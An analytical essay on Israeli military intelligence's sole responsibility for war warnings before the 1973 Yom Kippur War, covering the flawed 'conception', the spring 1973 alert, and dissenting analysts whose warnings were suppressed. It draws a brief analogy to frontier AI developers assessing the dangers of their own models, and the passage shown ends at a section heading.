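# Israeli Military Intelligence's Monopoly on Assessment Before the 1973 War, and AI Developers as Assessors of Their Own Models

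## How Israel assessed the danger of war in 1973

The Yom Kippur War began on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the holiest day of the Jewish year. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai peninsula and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli leaders knew that two large armies had gathered opposite their own, but until that morning they did not expect an all-out attack. The Military Intelligence Directorate of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), which Israelis call AMAN, was the only body responsible for telling them whether war was likely, and it had put the probability at low.

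People in artificial intelligence now also debate who should judge a danger. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do much of the work of deciding whether those models are dangerous, and they publish the results themselves. Whether they can learn anything from Israel's experience depends on what went wrong in 1973. Understanding that requires some knowledge of how the Israeli system worked and why it mattered so much.

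### Why Israel needed warning

When Israel was founded in 1948, its leaders expected to go on fighting larger neighbours for a long time. They chose a small standing army, mostly conscripts, and a much larger reserve of civilians who would report to their units in an emergency. According to The Conversation's *Israel-Hamas war may not restore Israelis’ support for military reserves*, they did so largely for economic reasons, because a big standing army would have tied up people and money that the country needed for its development. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, the planners of the early 1950s also knew that full-scale war could break out very suddenly. They accepted that risk because the country could not afford a large standing army.

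The Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire* puts the IDF's strength in October 1973 at about 75,000 people on active duty and 350,000 reservists. On the morning of the war, David Elazar, the Chief of Staff and the IDF's senior officer, told ministers that roughly a quarter of the force were regulars and three quarters were reservists. He said he needed 24 hours to call up the whole reserve, and that anyone he did not call that day, a Saturday, would be of no use until Monday morning. The Center for Israel Education (CIE) published translated minutes of the meeting in *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010). The Jerusalem Post's *Facing apocalypse* gives a longer figure of 48 to 72 hours, probably because it includes the time the men needed to collect their tanks and get them to the front.

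Two or three days is a long time to have few troops in place. When the fighting started, Israel had 177 tanks on the Golan Heights against 1,400 Syrian tanks, by CIE's figures, and 268 in Sinai against an Egyptian force of 2,200.

Calling up the reserves whenever the neighbours looked threatening would have hurt business, because the reservists also ran the shops and factories. It could also harm Israel diplomatically. On the morning of 6 October, Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted to start with 50,000 to 60,000 men, because a full call-up would look as if Israel were starting a war. Elazar wanted 200,000. He conceded that people would blame Israel for it, but thought the blame worth bearing "as long as we win".

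Israel could not mobilise at every alarm, but it had to mobilise before a real attack, so it relied on AMAN to tell the difference in time. AMAN's director assured the IDF that he could warn of any all-out attack early enough for an orderly call-up, and the war plans assumed about 48 hours' warning. The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the failure, found no grounds for so absolute a promise, but the army had relied on it in its planning. The IDF did have plans for the standing army and the air force to contain an attack until the reserves arrived, but the commission found that nobody had properly worked out how the regulars would stop an all-out surprise attack on both fronts at once.

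Kipnis (2023) disputes that warning was the main issue, arguing that the war did not surprise Israel's leaders and that a political instruction, given to the army long before, explains both the missing reserves and the decision not to strike first. The events of 6 October support this explanation for the decision not to strike first, but not for the missing reserves. By eight that morning the leaders were treating war as imminent, yet Dayan and the prime minister, Golda Meir, still refused Elazar's request for a pre-emptive strike. Tsoref writes in *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that they refused in order to keep American support. But Meir approved the large call-up of reserves within hours of receiving a warning she believed, despite the diplomatic consequences. If politics alone had kept the reservists at home, it is hard to see what changed overnight other than her estimate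 of the danger.

### Who collected, who assessed and who briefed

Intelligence officers distinguish reports from assessments. A report is an account of what a source saw or heard, such as a column of bridging equipment on a road or a conversation in Cairo. An assessment is a judgment of what all the reports together mean. The national estimate is the assessment on which a government bases its decisions about war and peace.

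Several Israeli organizations collected intelligence. AMAN, the military intelligence directorate, had its own collection units, including one that intercepted Arab military communications. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran agents abroad. The army's regional commands and the navy had small intelligence departments that watched the forces directly opposite them, though they did not see all of the most secret material. AMAN's Research Department alone turned the reports into the national estimate.

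The Foreign Ministry had a research unit that might have offered a second opinion. In 1963 a government commission recommended strengthening that unit as a counterweight to AMAN and giving the prime minister an intelligence adviser. The government left most of this undone, according to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning* (Roll, 2025), and AMAN still had no counterweight in 1973.

Six people matter in what follows:

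- Eli Zeira, a major general, had directed AMAN since October 1972. The commission found him highly gifted, very sure of himself and ready to act as "final arbiter" in intelligence matters.
- Aryeh Shalev, a brigadier general, had run the Research Department since the autumn of 1967.
- Zvi Zamir headed the Mossad, for which the prime minister was directly responsible.
- David Elazar, the Chief of Staff, was Zeira's military superior.
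- Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, was a former Chief of Staff himself, and Israel's most famous soldier.
- Golda Meir had been prime minister since 1969.

On 2 April 1974, the day after the commission published its first findings, tourism minister Moshe Kol asked Meir at a government meeting how the Mossad and AMAN had passed on warnings of war. She answered that the Mossad was of the highest importance for collecting reports but was "not an arm for assessment", and that it gave what it collected to AMAN. AMAN also collected reports, she said, but its main task was to assess everything that came in. The exchange is in the records that accompany the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

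Meir was under attack when she said this, and the account suited her because it attributed the mistake to AMAN. There is no real dispute about the formal arrangement, though. The commission found that for many years only AMAN had evaluated intelligence, and that its evaluation was the only one to reach the Chief of Staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the Cabinet. But Meir also told Kol that while she knew of no quarrel between the agencies over the reports themselves, "there was a matter of assessment". The archive's editors take this as a hint that the Mossad and AMAN interpreted the reports differently, even though only AMAN had the job of interpreting them.

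Zeira usually gave the briefing in person. Meir made her most sensitive decisions with a handful of ministers and officers, and for years she had kept the rest of the government out of such matters. Kol complained that he had learned of a possible war only at noon on the day it broke out. Meir said in her defence that she had mountains of intelligence material to go through and could not call a meeting over every item. That is a fair point about any head of government, and it is also why the estimate mattered so much, since busy leaders relied on it instead of reading all the material themselves.

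After the war, Zeira maintained that AMAN had committed only to reporting the enemy's capabilities and preparations, and that it had done so accurately. Those reports were largely accurate. In documents from the time, however, Israel's leaders also expected AMAN to judge what Egypt and Syria intended, and its chiefs did so without any sign of reluctance.

Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, found no parallel for this arrangement in the major Western powers or even the leading Communist ones. It had some logic, however, because Israel's most urgent dangers were military. Defenders of the arrangement could say that soldiers should therefore lead in judging those dangers, as some still do according to Roll's summary of the debate.

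### What "monopoly" can mean

Strictly speaking, an assessment monopoly exists when decision-makers receive the official assessment of a danger from only one body. People who say that AMAN had a monopoly often mean more than this, and they conflate things that can exist separately.

Military Intelligence (AMAN) had the sole mandate to assess the danger of war. Because the Mossad had no such duty, it had no reason to keep a staff of analysts, and it had no research unit of its own for this purpose. Its director, Zvi Zamir, could form an opinion about Egypt but had no department's work to support it.

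An agency that decides which sources to use and which reports to send upward has a different kind of power, because its critics may never see the evidence they would need. AMAN had much of this power but not all of it. It operated the "special means", secret listening devices inside Egypt from which Israel's leaders expected warning of an attack, and Zeira decided when to switch them on. AMAN did not have this control over the Mossad's agents. In November 1972, for instance, Meir's bureau received Mossad reports that Egypt planned to reopen fire on the canal.

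The word "monopoly" is misleading if it suggests that Meir heard only Military Intelligence's assessment. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a consultation she called on 1 December 1972 because of those November reports. Zeira, Zamir, Dayan, Elazar and others attended. Dayan, who was not an intelligence officer, opened the meeting by forecasting shooting on the canal in early 1973, with Syria probably joining in. Zeira put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". Zamir doubted this and thought Israel should assume that fighting could break out in any scenario.

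Two days later Zeira briefed the full government. The summary of this discussion contains nothing from Zamir, but several ministers objected. Zeira had called an Egyptian attack "an illogical act", and they warned against relying so heavily on logic. Meir concluded that war was not logical and should not happen, "but it might".

The prime minister voiced doubts, but they did not change the official estimate, which AMAN was still responsible for writing. Giving a second agency a mandate to write estimates might not be enough of a remedy, because the agency could still lack the best sources. A government could also seat a dissenter at every meeting but provide no analysts, leaving ministers to weigh a department's work against one person's hunch. Even several agencies with full mandates and full access could all believe the same wrong thing.

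### The conception

AMAN's view in 1973 is known in Israel as "the conception". The commission reduced it to two premises. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and above all to cripple Israel's military airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

The Egyptian premise was the conclusion of an argument:

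1. Egypt wanted Sinai back, and if it fought it would fight a large war to retake much of the peninsula.
2. In such a war the Israeli air force would destroy an Egyptian army in open desert, unless Egypt could first hit that air force at its bases.
3. To do so Egypt needed advanced strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet Union.
4. It did not yet have them in useful numbers, and senior Israeli officers thought it was still a couple of years away.

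It followed that Egypt would not attack yet. Given the premise about Syria, Syria would not attack either.

This reasoning was respectable. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in a morning, and Egypt's army in Sinai collapsed within days. In January 1970, during a long border war along the canal, Israeli aircraft bombed targets deep inside Egypt, whose defences could not stop them. AMAN also had excellent evidence that the Egyptians drew the same lesson. Bregman's *Israel's Wars, 1947–1993* traces the conception to documents from Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian close to President Anwar Sadat who was a Mossad agent. Bregman thinks Marwan later worked for Sadat against Israel, which other historians dispute. Even if he did, the early documents matched what Egyptian commanders were telling Sadat. In January 1972 most of them argued that the armed forces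 were not ready. Sadat's war minister, General Muhammad Sadiq, wanted a much stronger army before any fighting began, and stressed that Egypt could not challenge Israel in the air.

The theory also had a record of success, because Egypt had repeatedly threatened war without starting one. The scare of November 1972 ended the same way, with word that Sadat had postponed his plan to open fire. Each month without war was weaker confirmation of the theory than it seemed, because it was to be expected whether Egypt was unable to fight or was preparing to.

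In the second half of 1972 Sadat changed the plan to a limited war. He had concluded that the diplomatic stalemate over Sinai would not break by itself and that Egypt could not wait the five to ten years his generals might need. Under the new plan, the army would cross the canal, seize a strip of the east bank some ten to fifteen kilometres deep and hold it, to shake Israel's confidence and push the United States into pressing for a settlement. Sadat had once told his officers, deliberately exaggerating, that even ten centimetres of Sinai would do. Sadiq resisted the idea at a stormy meeting of the high command on 24 October 1972. Sadat dismissed him and appointed General Ahmad Ismail Ali, who began preparing for the war.

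Egypt could fight a war of this kind without the bombers. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side of the canal could cover a shallow bridgehead, and infantry with portable anti-tank missiles could fight off the Israeli armour sent to destroy it. Egyptian aircraft would bomb targets in Sinai, but Egypt did not have to cripple the airfields inside Israel, because its troops would stay within the missiles' cover. The argument above therefore failed at its first step, because Egypt could attack even if every assumption about air power in a deep desert war was true.

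AMAN was right that Syria would attack only together with Egypt, as it did after Sadat had made an alliance with the Syrian president, Hafiz al-Asad. But as long as AMAN was sure that Egypt would not attack, this correct belief gave it a reason to discount the Syrian army massing below the Golan Heights. Because of one outdated premise about Egypt, AMAN dismissed the evidence on both fronts, reading the Egyptian concentration as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive.

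The Israelis noticed some of the change. They counted Sadiq's dismissal among the signs that Egypt was turning warlike. At the December consultation, Zamir predicted that the Egyptian army would avoid big campaigns and that Sadat would join with Syria in "a small war" of the kind his forces were then preparing to fight. This was very close to Sadat's idea, although Zamir expected local harassment rather than fighting along the whole canal. Zamir later maintained that the Mossad had passed on information about the new strategy, which Zeira denied. Whether or not it had, AMAN kept asking if Egypt had the aircraft and missiles for the old strategy. Zeira had inherited the conception from his predecessors, and he took over AMAN in the same month that Sadat dismissed Sadiq.

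### The attack

Zeira told the army at about half past four on the morning of 6 October that war would begin at six that evening. It began at about two in the afternoon, while the reserves were still assembling. Over the next two days Israel came so close to disaster that Meir later said the country had not faced so grave a danger even in 1948. The reservists then turned the battle on both fronts, and by the ceasefire in late October Israeli guns were within range of Damascus and Israeli troops were on the west bank of the canal. CIE counts 2,569 Israeli soldiers dead and 7,500 wounded, and around 10,000 Egyptian and 4,000 Syrian dead. Other counts put the Israeli dead slightly above 2,600.

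A frontier developer in 2026 resembles AMAN in some respects. It runs most of the tests on its own models, chooses much of what outsiders get to see, and writes the risk assessment that everyone else starts from. Unlike AMAN, it also has a product to sell, which counts against it. The Israeli record can help answer whether a second assessor would have caught the mistake, or would have read the same reports, accepted the same premises and agreed. That is a narrower question than whether such a body should be trusted.

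## The alert of spring 1973, when the agency's reassurance proved right

Twice in Zeira's first eight months as director, good sources reported that Egypt was about to go to war. Both times Zeira said that it probably would not, and no attack came. The second time, the Chief of Staff had spent a good deal of money preparing for one. By the autumn of 1973, Israel's leaders trusted Zeira to tell a real threat from an empty one, although no war had followed either warning, so neither had tested his ability to detect one.

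### The first scare

In November 1972 the Mossad reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and to prepare a bigger operation after that, though he might not go through with it. At Meir's consultation on 1 December, Zeira put the chance of a canal crossing "close to zero". According to the Israel State Archives, he also thought a war of attrition, a long exchange of fire along the canal like that of 1969–70, very unlikely. He considered a helicopter raid into Sinai to fire a few rockets, mainly for propaganda, likelier but still improbable. Sadat had expelled his Soviet military experts that year, and Zeira believed that Egypt had lost confidence in its own strength and feared that a defeat would weaken it in the talks expected in 1973.

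Elazar accepted this estimate but did not think it settled what the army should do. He said Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things", such as expelling the Soviets, so the IDF had to prepare anyway. He also raised the possibility of a simultaneous Egyptian and Syrian attack, which was roughly the war that came ten months later. Both men thought it improbable, but Elazar wanted to strike Syria first if it ever looked imminent.

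When the full government met on 3 December, Zeira conceded that "in our region, logic doesn't always work". Dayan found his reasoning sound but incomplete. Under the estimate, Egypt could not fight and Sadat had no other way out of his troubles, so he might open fire on any given date. Zerach Warhaftig, one of the ministers who objected to relying on logic, thought Egypt's behaviour was very logical in the long run. Meir suggested that Sadat, who was in difficulty at home and had concluded that the United States would not press Israel, might open fire together with Syria to end the stalemate.

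That is close to why Sadat went to war in October. But Meir and her ministers offered a different view of Sadat without offering different evidence, and most of the objectors were also worried about the harshness of Israel's raids into Syria. When Sadat postponed his plan, Zeira proved right about the date, though Meir had better explained Sadat's motive.

### A warning with a date

The warnings resumed in April 1973, when Marwan, the Mossad's agent close to Sadat, and a second source in the Egyptian military began reporting that Sadat was preparing for war, according to a book review in the magazine Open. An Israeli army study of hurried preparations for war, *האצת תהליכי בניין הכוח בצה"ל ערב מלחמות* (2011), reports that on 16 April Zeira told the General Staff, the IDF's high command, that the latest intelligence pointed to war on 15 May. He added that he thought it improbable.

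Meir discussed the matter with her closest advisers at her residence on 18 April. Six days later, according to minutes that The Jerusalem Post quotes, Zeira told her and other ministers that authorised sources expected Egypt and Syria to launch simultaneous air and ground attacks within the next month. He still thought Egypt was unlikely to open fire in May. He argued that Egypt knew it could not win and was exaggerating the threat of war to convince the world that it was ready to fight.

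Elazar also called the probability of war low, but he and Zeira drew different conclusions from that. He told the Agranat Commission in January 1974 that in the army's vocabulary slim chances meant "will not happen", whereas in the spring he had thought the chances were slim but higher than at any time since 1967. Ynetnews' *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public* reports that he told Meir that Egypt was thinking and speaking about war and that eventually there would be one. Elazar was defending his career when he testified, but his actions in April fit his account, since he began preparing the army for a war that both men considered unlikely.

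Dayan supported the preparations. Some of the new warnings came from Zamir's own agent, but Zamir still had no research staff to contest AMAN's interpretation of them.

Under the conception, Egypt would not attack without long-range air power. In April Egypt received Mirage jets from Libya and Hunters from Iraq, so AMAN had some reason to reconsider. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, an article on the failure, argues that this delivery met the condition. Israel passed its information and analysis to the White House and the CIA, the IDF updated its plans down to division level, and the government instructed the IDF to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

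Zeira did not change his estimate. AMAN could reasonably have answered that a few squadrons were not enough to cripple Israel's airfields, and in September it was still telling the government that the Arab air forces were too weak. But unless AMAN had said in advance how many aircraft would be enough, it could give that answer after any delivery.

### What the alert bought

Elazar closed the discussion of 16 April by ordering a long list of preparations, which he wanted done quietly. The IDF called the alert Blue-White. It ran from April to August and did not involve a general call-up of the reserves. Much of it consisted of doing in 1973 what the army had planned to do later:

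- The IDF had meant to form a new division in March 1974. In May it decided to have the division ready by 15 June 1973.
- It kept a regular battalion that it had planned to disband, and it brought forward training and the formation of several reserve units.
- In the north it dug 12 kilometres of anti-tank ditches and prepared 121 kilometres of tracks for tanks and guns on the Golan Heights. It also moved the stores from which two brigades of reservists would collect their equipment.
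- It acquired hundreds of radios and more equipment for crossing the canal.
- From late May its officers tested the procedures for calling up reservists, which included checking their addresses.

All this cost 60 million Israeli pounds on top of the existing budget, or about 273 million shekels at 2011 prices. The spending proved useful in October. Major General Israel Tal, Elazar's deputy, later wrote that the army that went to war that month was stronger than the one the IDF had planned to have in 1974 and 1975. The Agranat Commission found that moving the northern stores had made a decisive difference to how fast the reserve brigades arrived to stop the Syrians.

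Elazar had not always favoured spending on readiness. In 1972 he told his headquarters to put more resources into building up the army than into day-to-day alertness, because an army on constant alert might be weaker when war came years later. Blue-White partly avoided this trade-off, because most of what it paid for stayed useful after the alert ended.

The alert added tanks and ditches to Israel's defence plan, but it did much less to make the generals reconsider how a war would go. On 19 April Elazar asked the air force commander, Motti Hod, what precautions might deter an attack. Hod answered that the air force could make up for the shortage of tanks in Sinai "like an umbrella" and could hold off any Egyptian beachhead for 24 hours. Hacohen quotes this reply in *The Yom Kippur War* as an example of what the high command had failed to think through. By then Egypt had built a dense belt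 of anti-aircraft missiles along the canal. Dayan had told the December consultation that Egypt's anti-aircraft weapons were better than before and that Israel would lose planes and pilots if it attacked from the air.

### Why Egypt did not attack in May

The middle of May passed quietly, and the Egyptian army stood down. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat had meant to attack.

According to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), Sadat did intend to go to war in the spring of 1973. His Syrian ally Asad asked him to wait, because the Soviet Union had agreed to supply Syria with tanks and anti-aircraft missiles and the Syrian army needed a few months to absorb them. Shai, in *Golda Meir*, also believes that Egypt and Syria intended to attack that spring, but holds that Soviet pressure stopped them. These explanations are compatible,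 since Moscow could have urged delay while Asad had his own reasons to want it.

Sadat gave another version in his memoirs, writing that he had never intended a war in May and had staged the preparations to mislead Israel. This is plausible, since Egypt did disguise its build-up in the autumn as an exercise. Zeira told the ministers roughly the same thing on 24 April, except that he thought the show was meant for the world. But a postponed war seems more likely. Sadat had reason to prefer his version, because a ruse sounds better than a war put off at an ally's request. His new war minister had also been preparing a real campaign since the previous autumn, and Egypt and Syria fought it within five months.

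If that is right, the April warnings were accurate when the agents gave them and became wrong only when Sadat changed his mind. Marwan would have deserved more trust after May, not less. If Sadat was bluffing, Zeira had understood him correctly, but went wrong by relying on the same understanding in October, when the preparations were real. Israel's leaders could not tell whether Sadat had changed his mind or been bluffing, because either way they would have seen an army gather and then disperse.

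They also could not easily conclude that Blue-White had deterred Egypt. Elazar had deterrence in mind when he questioned Hod, but he had also ordered the preparations to be inconspicuous.

### Who gained from the quiet

Zeira gained the most, because the events of May made his certainty look like good judgment. Insiders praised him as the one general who had stayed calm, and QOSHE adds that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analyses afterwards. Some officers had been uneasy about him from the start. Danny Matt, who commanded a paratroop brigade, said after an early lecture by Zeira that he "would have preferred an intelligence chief less certain about things".

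Elazar's position was more awkward. He had not predicted war, only prepared for it, so the quiet did not prove him wrong. But he had spent 60 million pounds preparing for a war that did not come. For Zamir and the Mossad, every deadline that passed made the next warning from Marwan easier to discount. Meir still had doubts about relying on logic. In one of the discussions that The Jerusalem Post quotes, she told her colleagues that whatever the reason a war breaks out, "it is a war, and then it has its own logic". But she had been saying something similar since December, and Zeira had now been right twice.

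AMAN's analysts also grew more confident. Shai writes that their belief that the IDF deterred the Arabs drew most of its strength from the events of April, and that in September they dismissed new signs of war as false alarms. In May, Zeira had also given a second assurance, which people easily confused with his forecast that Egypt would not attack that month. He doubted that Egypt could cross the canal by surprise, and he said "I can promise a warning on the subject of the crossing". The forecast came true, but the promise went untested because Egypt did not cross. Yet Elazar relied on the promise even while he was preparing for war. He told the commission that he had thought Israel would always have basic warning.

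That reliance may explain better than the cost of Blue-White why Israel did not order another alert in time. In April Elazar had acted on a danger that AMAN rated as low. In the week before the war he did not ask for even a partial call-up, though the Agranat Commission thought he should have recommended one at the start of that week. The expense of the spring alert probably made him more cautious, and calling up reservists would have taken people from their jobs, with nothing left to show for it if no attack came. But when Elazar explained why he had not expected the Egyptian exercise to turn into a war, he cited AMAN's certainty rather than money.

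### What a quiet record can show

Zeira's success in May was weak evidence that he would detect a real attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government has one forecaster and at first thinks he is equally likely to be *discerning* or *empty*. A discerning forecaster says "no war" in 90% of false alarms and before 20% of real attacks. An empty forecaster says "no war" every time.

Now there is an alarm, the forecaster says "no war", and no war comes. A discerning forecaster had a 90% chance of getting this right and an empty one a 100% chance. The probability that he is empty is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. His success has made it slightly *more* likely that he can never warn. More successes of the same kind make it worse:

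| What the government observes | Chance if discerning | Chance if empty | Belief that he is empty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm, he says "no war" | 90% | 100% | 53% |
| Ten false alarms, he says "no war" each time | 35% | 100% | 74% |
| One real attack, he says "no war" | 20% | 100% | 83% |
| One real attack, he says "war" | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Counting correct forecasts does not help much to distinguish a discerning forecaster from one who always reassures. If one alarm in ten is real, the discerning forecaster is right 89% of the time and the other is right 90% of the time.

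The quiet in May was evidence against anyone who predicted war at every alarm, and it was fair to conclude that Zeira did not panic. Israel's leaders could also examine his reasons, which the example leaves out, and some did in December. But a record made only of quiet outcomes, however long, cannot show that an assessor would notice a real danger.

A second official assessor would not have solved this problem by itself, because comparing two records during a quiet period favours whichever assessor warns less often. If the Mossad had been writing its own estimates in April and had predicted war for 15 May, it would have lost standing when the day passed, and ministers would have had another reason to believe AMAN.

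Israel had faced a real and sudden change on a few earlier occasions. These were a better test of the system, though not of Zeira, who was not yet running AMAN. *האצת תהליכי בניין הכוח בצה"ל ערב מלחמות* mentions two of them. In early 1960 the IDF was surprised to discover that an Egyptian division had taken up forward positions in Sinai. In February and March 1967 the General Staff assumed in its planning that the Arab states were unlikely to start an all-out war before 1970. It abandoned that view on 19 May, by which time Egyptian troops were moving in Sinai, and war began on 5 June.

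## Analysts and officers who disagreed with the estimate

By the end of September 1973 Egypt and Syria had again massed troops opposite Israel, and AMAN again told the government that war was unlikely. This time several intelligence officers disagreed, including some in AMAN's Research Department. Most of their warnings got no further than a superior officer, and none reached the government as an alternative estimate.

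### Officers outside AMAN's headquarters

On 1 October the Egyptian army began an exercise called Tahrir ("Liberation") 41. It held such exercises twice a year to practise crossing the canal and conquering Sinai. The same day Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer at Southern Command, the headquarters for the Sinai front, wrote a paper suggesting that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. On 3 October he wrote another, pointing to Egyptian preparations that did not fit an exercise.

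According to The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment*, observers on the Israeli bank could see large convoys entering the Egyptian lines and Egyptian soldiers raising their sand ramparts every day to get a better line of fire into the Israeli rear. The soldiers were also preparing dozens of launch sites for rubber boats. Albert Mandler, who commanded the armoured division in Sinai, also suspected that these preparations meant war.

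Siman-Tov gave his papers to David Gedaliah, the command's chief intelligence officer. Gedaliah agreed with AMAN that Egypt was holding an exercise, and he did not forward the papers. The Agranat Commission uncovered the episode after the war.

As a lieutenant in a regional command, Siman-Tov would not have seen reports from the Mossad's agents. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, writes in *Between Two Failures* that one of these agents warned that Tahrir 41 was a cover for war. AMAN's analysts had the agent's warning but not Siman-Tov's papers, which supported it with separate evidence.

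In the north, the Syrian army had begun moving up slowly in early August and moved faster in September. AMAN thought that Syria wanted revenge or feared another Israeli strike, which was plausible because Israeli pilots had shot down twelve Syrian MiGs on 13 September for the loss of one aircraft. But Hagai Mann, the chief intelligence officer of Northern Command, decided in the days before the war that the reinforcements near the border meant Syria was preparing to attack.

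Mann's judgment did not reach AMAN's leaders. He later complained of poor relations with Aryeh Shalev, the head of the Research Department, and thought the department did not understand how Northern Command saw things. No one told him about Meir's secret meeting with King Hussein of Jordan on 25 September, at which the Jordanians described Syria's deployment and war plan, although he needed that information as much as any officer.

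Rami Luntz, the head of naval intelligence, noticed changes in the Egyptian navy's activity and also concluded that they were preparations for war. He warned the navy's commander, Benjamin Telem, on 30 September, the day before the exercise began, according to Bob in *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*. But Telem had no part in writing the national estimate, and Luntz's conclusion did not reach AMAN's leaders either. Like Mann, Luntz could not see all of AMAN's most secret sources.

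Not having access to the secret material may have helped those who disagreed. The conception rested largely on stolen documents about what Egypt's leaders thought they needed before they could fight. Officers who had not read those documents had less reason to explain away the troops and ships they were watching. They also had an easier question to answer, since they followed what the enemy's forces were doing, while AMAN had to say what the enemy's leaders intended. If so, giving a second agency full access to the secret material would have had a drawback, because its analysts would have learned the conception from the same documents.

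### Objections inside AMAN

Aviezer Yaari headed Branch 5 of the Research Department, which covered Syria. On 1 October he passed information that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack to Northern Command's intelligence officer, according to Gordon and Moshkovitz (2026), in *Aviezer Yaari, IDF general rebuked over Yom Kippur War warning, dies*. His superiors summoned him for a reprimand and told him that he had to present AMAN's official assessment, which was that "nothing was happening". (The obituary says that he also warned Mandler, which is odd, because Mandler was in Sinai.)

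Yaari had better access than Mann to secret material, but his subject was Syria. AMAN believed that Syria would attack only together with Egypt, so Yaari's findings about Syria could not settle whether there would be a war. AMAN relied on Branch 6, the Egyptian branch, for that judgment, and its head, Lieutenant Colonel Yona Bandman, did not expect war. Within the branch, Albert Sudai, who ran the political section, thought the estimate was wrong.

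Yoel Ben-Porat commanded Unit 848, which intercepted Arab communications for AMAN. He became uneasy because the Egyptian activity had spread beyond the area of the exercise. He told Zeira that he accepted the analysts' view that this was an exercise but, in case they were wrong, wanted to call up 100 to 150 reservists to help him check.

Zeira refused. *Israel had enough info to prepare for 1973 Yom Kippur war* (Cohen, 2014) quotes Ben-Porat's account of the exchange. According to Ben-Porat, Zeira answered that intelligence officers were there to "protect the nerves of the country" and should not alarm the public or disrupt business. He would not allow Ben-Porat "even a quarter of a reservist". The cost of a mobilisation, which had worried Elazar since the spring, cannot explain this answer. Israel had about 350,000 reservists, and the absence of 150 would not have noticeably affected the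 economy.

Ben-Porat also told the Agranat Commission about an intercepted message he had translated himself. Its sender used the word "war" and connected it with the departure of Soviet advisers. Ben-Porat thought it plainly meant war and that the IDF could have started calling up the reserves an hour later. Cohen dates the message to 3 October, but that is probably too early, because the Soviet evacuation began on the night of 4 October and Unit 848 deciphered a telegram matching that description on the afternoon of the 5th. If this was the message, it arrived less than a day before the attack and only about half a day before the warning Israel finally acted on.

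Ben-Porat had reason to stress how much his unit had delivered, because others had accused it of producing too little about a coming war. But according to Bob, he admitted to the commission that his unit tended to look back at earlier wars and had too few capable soldiers with good Arabic. As a collector of signals, he would not normally have seen the Mossad's reports from its agents, and the Research Department decided what his own intercepts meant.

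Yosef Zeira, the director's nephew, ran a unit in AMAN. The way the Egyptian troops were moving and the number of weapons they carried made him doubt that the Egyptians were holding an exercise. He told the commission that AMAN intimidated people who disagreed, and that he had to leave a meeting because he would not take back his opinion.

### The review of 5 October

On 5 October, the day before the attack, AMAN circulated a review titled *Alert Status and Activity in Syria and Egypt*, which described the situation as of ten that morning. It was mainly a long list of signs of war.

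By then, lookouts and intercepts had shown AMAN huge ammunition convoys and a higher state of alert in the Egyptian air force and army. Egyptian soldiers had cleared minefields along the canal and prepared crossing points. On 4 October, Israeli aircraft had photographed the front for the first time in nine days, and analysts counted 1,350 tanks and 2,000 artillery pieces on the Egyptian side. Bar-Joseph (2003) argues in *Intelligence failure and the need for cognitive closure* that the signs listed in the review should have convinced any experienced reader that Egypt and Syria were about to attack.

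In paragraph 40, AMAN drew the opposite conclusion. It admitted that the emergency deployment on the canal looked like a sign of an attack, but estimated that Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces with the IDF, and therefore "the probability that they intend to resume fighting is low".

The middle step repeats the conception, and nothing in the list supported it. AMAN used its belief about how Egypt saw the balance of forces to explain away the deployment. But the deployment was some of the best evidence AMAN had of how Egypt saw that balance, because an army that clears minefields and prepares crossing points may have decided that it can cross.

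AMAN was leaving out a lot, as a rough calculation shows. An analyst who starts by giving war a 5% chance, and thinks preparations like these are ten times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, should raise the chance of war to about a third. To stay at 5%, he would have to believe that Egypt was just as likely to make such preparations for an exercise as for an attack.

According to Bar-Joseph, five of the six senior analysts covering Egypt and Syria in AMAN's Research Department thought by this stage that war was certain or highly likely. The sixth was presumably Bandman. None of the political and military leaders who received AMAN's estimates knew about the disagreement.

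Bandman, however, told the Agranat Commission that most analysts still thought on 5 October that Egypt was holding an exercise, according to Bob. This and Bar-Joseph's account could both be true if Bandman was counting junior analysts as well, but they may simply conflict. Bandman had an obvious interest in showing that he had not been alone. The commission took testimony from only five officers of the Research Department, and AMAN did not study its own failure until 1998, when it asked Bar-Joseph to do so. His interviewees were recalling events from 25 years earlier, and he warned that their memories might have changed. Yaari's reprimand, the navy's warnings and Siman-Tov's papers are consistent with Bar-Joseph's account, though only Yaari was one of the department's senior analysts.

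If his count is even roughly right, AMAN already contained a second opinion, and Israel needed a way to get it to the people making the decisions rather than a second agency. In his 1998 study, which the IDF published in 2023 as *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure*, Bar-Joseph says that a good strategic warning has to be clear and strong enough to persuade political leaders to act, and early enough for them to do so. A lieutenant's paper would hardly have met that standard even if Gedaliah had sent it on, but a review reporting that five of AMAN's six senior specialists expected war might well have.

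The evidence had some effect even without such a warning. On the morning of 5 October, after seeing what the photographs showed, Elazar declared a level of alert that the IDF had not used since 1967 and sent regular units to the front, but he did not call up the reserves.

### Zeira, Bandman and the need for a settled answer

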